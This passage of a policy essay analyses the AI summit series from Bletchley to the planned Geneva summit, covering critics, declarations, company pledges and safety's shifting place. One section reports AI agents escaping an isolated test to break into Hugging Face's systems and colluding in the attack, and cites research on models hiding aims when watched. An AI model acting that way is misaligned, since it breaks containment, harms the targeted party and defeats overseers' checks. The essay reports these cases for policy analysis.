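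The month before, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay in a series by the AI Now Institute, the Aapti Institute and The Maybe, had made a broader case. It said the summits' original vision had "diluted" as the focus moved from safety to action and then impact, a complaint similar to Miailhe's. But it also faulted the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul for covering "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and neglecting jobs, competition and children's safety online. It added that because the promises were voluntary, they could create an illusion of progress while companies carried on as before.

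The critics expected Delhi to present attractive themes in a "defanged" form. "Democratising AI", for instance, could mean challenging the few companies that control most computing power and data, or it could mean giving more people access to those companies' products. They pointed to UPI, India's open system for digital payments. Its promoters present this kind of public infrastructure as an alternative to Big Tech, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate UPI. They feared that Indian AI start-ups might likewise become "barnacles on the hull" of foreign companies.

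The payments example shows that wide access can leave power concentrated. Access still has value, because the vegetable seller whom Krishnan described at CSIS can build up a payment record whichever company owns the app. The essay is most useful as a reminder that organisers who measure "impact" by counting users will miss who sets the terms.

Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, looked for evidence in the summit's programme in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Gupta reported that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the 793 public events, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent. Chief executives had their own round table, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable. Words such as "surveillance",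 "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions. Gupta called this keyword analysis rough, and speakers can raise subjects that a title leaves out.

His stronger example is the G20, where the summit's commitments did not constrain India at home. Under India's presidency, the group adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period, India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency activists, badly weakens the right to information.

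Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) recalled the organisation's 2024 documentation of how an automated system in the state of Telangana excluded thousands of people from social protection, including support with food, income and housing. The case would have fitted the Delhi agenda well because it shows AI's impact on poor people, but a showcase of successful applications has no natural place for it.

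In April 2026, Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* described Delhi as continuing Paris's move away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national champions. They cited Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who praised India for holding the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only. Nelson also noted that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology chief executives attended, and that the summit clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo wanted solidarity to "make a comeback", although they also wrote that the summits had never made it central, even at Bletchley.

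### Where the critics contradict each other

Wildeford and Miailhe treat Bletchley as the standard that later summits failed to meet, while the AI Now essayists saw it as part of the problem. Two of those essayists, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026), went further after Delhi. They wrote in *Beyond Impact Lingo* that talk of superintelligence and existential risk "centers the delusions of billionaires", whereas "impact" at least concerns people's needs, though weakly and without involving them. They wanted to keep the word "impact", which India had chosen, and give it real content. Their remark about billionaires is a poor answer to Bengio or Russell, academics who based their concern partly on experiments.

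The two groups also disagree about voluntary promises. Wildeford thought the companies' safety commitments were working as intended, apart from Mistral's, while Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues saw such promises as a substitute for enforceable law. Some safety advocates also want binding rules, but their rules would not necessarily apply to the same organisations. A law on testing frontier models, for example, would not cover a state welfare system in Telangana, and a ban on police facial recognition would not limit what frontier companies build.

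Some critics do not fit into a single group. The Balanced Economy Project's *India's AI Summit* regretted that the Delhi summit paid little attention to either AI safety or the concentration of market power. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* doubted that safety had dropped out of the discussion in Delhi, and asked whose safety people meant.

The Paris and Delhi summits also provided a rough test of Mitchell's claim that talk of existential risk had drowned out present harms. If that talk had been the main obstacle, present harms should have received more attention once the organisers turned to other subjects. Gupta, Amnesty, and Alanoca and Okolo all found that rights and accountability remained marginal in Delhi. By their accounts, much of the attention once given to existential risk went to investment and national ambition instead.

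## What changed besides the name

The hosts and their critics disagree on four questions for which there is evidence: how much of the agenda still dealt with safety, whether larger summits produce weaker commitments, whether the danger from AI had decreased by 2026, and how much the hosts caused the shift away from safety.

### Safety's place on the agenda

Safety was the main subject at Bletchley Park. Six months later in Seoul, it shared the programme with innovation and inclusion, and the organisers dropped the word from the title, calling the meeting the AI Seoul Summit. In Paris, safety was one of five themes. An Indian draft from May 2025 made it one of four tracks, but at the Delhi summit it was one of seven themes, called chakras.

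The number of themes roughly indicates how seriously organisers took each one. Transformer criticised the Indian programme but said Delhi might be slightly better than Paris, where the hosts had "largely ignored and minimized the risks". India at least gave safety a working group that was expected to produce results.

India chaired all seven working groups alongside foreign co-chairs, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Members of Balaraman Ravindran's group on Safe and Trusted AI, which Brazil and Japan co-chaired, met at IIT Madras in December 2025. They wanted to apply safety and governance principles in ways that suited local conditions, according to the university's event notice, CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026* (2025).

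The group planned a "trusted AI commons", which would collect tools for evaluating models and reducing bias. It also planned a "global governance framework for AI", but Transformer could learn very little about it. IndiaAI's official list of results, *Key Outcomes*, includes a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" and a "Guidance Note on AI Governance". The guidance note is probably what remained of the governance framework. From its title, the commons framework sounds more like a plan than a working platform.

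In the summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments recognised the commons as "voluntary and non-binding". The working group dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the word "safety" does not appear in the text. The signatories thought it important to better understand the "potential security aspects" of AI and recognised the value of industry-led voluntary measures, but they did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

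They could have drawn on more specific ideas. The new International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio presented in Delhi, discussed "if-then" commitments, as Brookings noted. A company that makes one agrees in advance to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.

But officials had settled the wording before the summit began. The paragraph on security appears word for word in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that circulated in Brussels on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. No government seems to have explained the choice of "secure", but it may have made it easier for the United States to sign, since Vice-President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

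People who attended the summit had a different impression from the one the text gives. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Ashley Casovan of IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, wrote that there was so much talk of cooperation and shared tools that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the Bletchley discussions. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute as saying that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

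Casovan and Brakel can both be right, because people still discussed safety in Delhi but governments left it almost entirely out of what they agreed. Recordings of the sessions would show how much time speakers spent on severe risks, which is a better measure than the number of themes or the titles of events. The working group can be judged by whether anyone outside India uses the commons.

### What companies and governments promised

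Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below them. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Nobody could enforce these promises, but outsiders could check whether each company had published a framework by the deadline, and they could see that Mistral had not.

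The Paris hosts sought no new safety promises, and the new promises in Delhi were about other subjects. On 19 February a group of companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among them, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The companies agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that policymakers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to test their models more thoroughly in neglected languages and cultural settings.

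Abhishek Singh had wanted the first of these. Shortly before the summit, he told Transformer that governments could use such data to plan retraining, and that getting companies to agree was still a "work in progress". *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) attributes the second to years of research and advocacy by specialists in language technology. The second has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Swahili.

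A company could keep both Delhi commitments and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. On severe risks, they are clearly weaker than the commitments from Seoul. Stuart Russell still told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

The company pledges are among the better outcomes of the Delhi summit by the organisers' own standard of measurable results. Anyone can check before the next summit whether a company has published its usage data and its test results in other languages. Good usage data could also show who uses AI and for what, which would give the organisers part of the baseline they lacked.

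The declaration does much worse by that standard. It contains no targets, deadlines or budgets. Its signatories mostly "take note of" projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a network of scientific institutions, and describe nearly all of these projects as voluntary.

Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology in India over two years. Nolan reported that Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, had pledged $110 billion over seven years, and that its rival Adani had pledged $100 billion by 2035. Together the pledges total $210 billion, but much of the money may arrive long after the two years are over. Investment can be measured, but the totals would show only what companies had spent on data centres, not whether a clinic or a school had improved.

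The declaration's final list of signatories has ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Brookings took the American signature as a hint that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation. At the same summit, though, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That position was compatible with supporting the declaration, which sets no binding rules.

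What a summit's host asks for seems to matter more than how many countries attend. In Delhi the hosts asked for usage data and largely got it, at a meeting with far more governments than Bletchley. Seoul was smaller than Paris or Delhi, but it also took place earlier, with Britain as co-chair and before the American government changed, so the four meetings don't establish that broad summits produce weak commitments. Nobody knows whether companies would have made new safety promises in Paris if the hosts had asked. A fair test would be a broad summit whose host pressed companies for dated promises on severe risks, and there has not been one yet.

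### The proposal for two tracks

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Lucia Velasco and her co-authors wanted to avoid choosing between a broad summit and a focused one. The widely circulated version dates from January 2026, but they wrote the paper before the Paris meeting, so they were predicting the problem rather than judging the Paris or Delhi summits. The 29 other contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind and at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though not all of them agree with every recommendation.

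They argued mainly that a forum achieves more when its subject is clear, and cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They considered three possible subjects for the summits: the safety of advanced AI alone, which they associated with Bletchley; both its safety and its benefits, which they associated with Seoul; and advanced AI together with wider topics such as the future of work, which they associated with France's plans. They worried that the French approach would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into older disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

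Under their plan, countries would join the core track on advanced AI based on criteria such as AI capabilities, concentration of experts and legal authority over leading developers. The host would set the agenda for the broad track, but the core countries would set the agenda for their own.

The core countries would also choose the hosts from among themselves, two years in advance and with some rotation between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would work together to keep the series focused on its purpose. Under these rules, a leader could no longer get the summit by offering to host it at the end of a speech, as Modi did. India might have qualified for the core group because of its many engineers, but it would have needed the other members' votes to host, and it could not have changed the main subject alone.

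The plan would protect the focus on safety from a host with other interests, but less from the core countries themselves. The United States would have to be a member because most of the leading AI companies are American, and a government that rejects global governance of AI could block progress more easily in a small group than in a large one. The proposal therefore depends on the leading powers still wanting to discuss the risks together, which was easier to assume before Paris.

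### Whether the danger had receded

Singh told Transformer that the worst had not come true, but he also cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), as an example of the risks that remained. There was stronger evidence of remaining risk in warnings that Transformer noted from only a week earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

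In July 2026, five months after the summit, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cybersecurity abilities. The evaluation organisation METR published an investigation in August and found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and joined in the attack.

This was not the worst outcome either, and Singh's sentence is still true as he said it. But the Bletchley Declaration listed loss of control among its dangers, and in July it happened to a leading company, on a small scale, during a test that was meant to be contained. That makes it hard to argue that loss of control was only a concern in 2023.

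What new models can do in tests and how often they get past the limits their developers set are a better guide to the danger than the number of quiet years. But Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that, even in good tests, a model that hides an aim while testers are watching leaves the same record as one that never had it. They want testers to be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Until testers can do this reliably, tests will be better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it has gone.

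### Whether the hosts caused the shift

Like France and India, Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety", though neither was hosting a summit at the time. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anne Bouverot was already defending the word "action" in July 2024, when the British and American institutes were less than a year old and still had "safety" in their names, so France was not following them. India was using the name "AI Impact Summit" by 28 May 2025, just before the American institute changed its name, so it was not following that change either. Indian officials could have taken a cue from the British, or from Vance's speech in Paris, but Modi's own speeches there are enough to explain the name.

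Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat the new names for institutes and summits as separate decisions with separate causes. They think all of these decisions move away from treating pre-release checks for catastrophic risks as the main public concern. They do not investigate the causes, so their claim that the decisions were independent is more of an assumption than a finding, though it fits the dates.

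They also report changes in the opposite direction. The British institute and several private organisations gained more access to models for testing before release, and at least thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened rules on AI after 2019, including India, which formally released its guidelines in the month of the Delhi summit. The American centre still convenes an international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings. Much of the safety work therefore continued, and in places grew, while governments stopped using the word "safety".

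An institute can keep testing models under any name because it has staff and a budget. But a summit consists largely of its agenda and whatever the participants agree to, so when safety loses its place in those, little of the summit's safety work remains.

Many other governments also appear to have shared India's priorities. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The submissions were not a representative sample, but they suggest that the shift from safety to access matched what other governments wanted, though not necessarily what experts and campaigners wanted.

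The hosts probably chose the timing and wording of a change that many governments were ready to accept. Drafts of the declarations could show more precisely who did what. The version of the Delhi text that circulated in Brussels was already "revised", so an earlier version must have existed. If that version said "safe" where the final text says "secure", the governments' comments on it would show who asked for the change.

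### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 and has dropped the descriptive word from the official name, "Geneva AI Summit". Katharina Frey, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, said that the name "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality", according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). A summit with a neutral name can still have an agenda that is not neutral, as Seoul's did.

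The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the organisers have two priorities: to use AI for prosperity and progress, and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Safety is part of one of these two priorities, which makes it more prominent than it was in India, where it was one of seven chakras. But "safe use" could refer to the careful use of AI in hospitals and banks as easily as to the safety of the most powerful models. The Swiss government has left the plan open so that it can respond to new developments. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit.

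At the UN meeting in July, Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, spoke for about forty countries and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He also wants the Geneva summit to stress the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that two days after the UN meeting he called international governance of AI a good thing if it was "minimal". His list of threats is closer to the concerns of human rights groups than to those of Bengio or Russell.

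Others in Switzerland want more. Gerhard Andrey, a member of parliament, wrote in November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photograph (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). Daniel Stauffacher, founder of the ICT4Peace Foundation, opened an article in the newspaper Le Temps with the break-in at Hugging Face. He has also called on Switzerland to take up AI's extreme risks (ICT4Peace, *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*).

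On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham plans to pursue it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so the country that founded the AI summits is now taking their original subject, safety, to a different forum.
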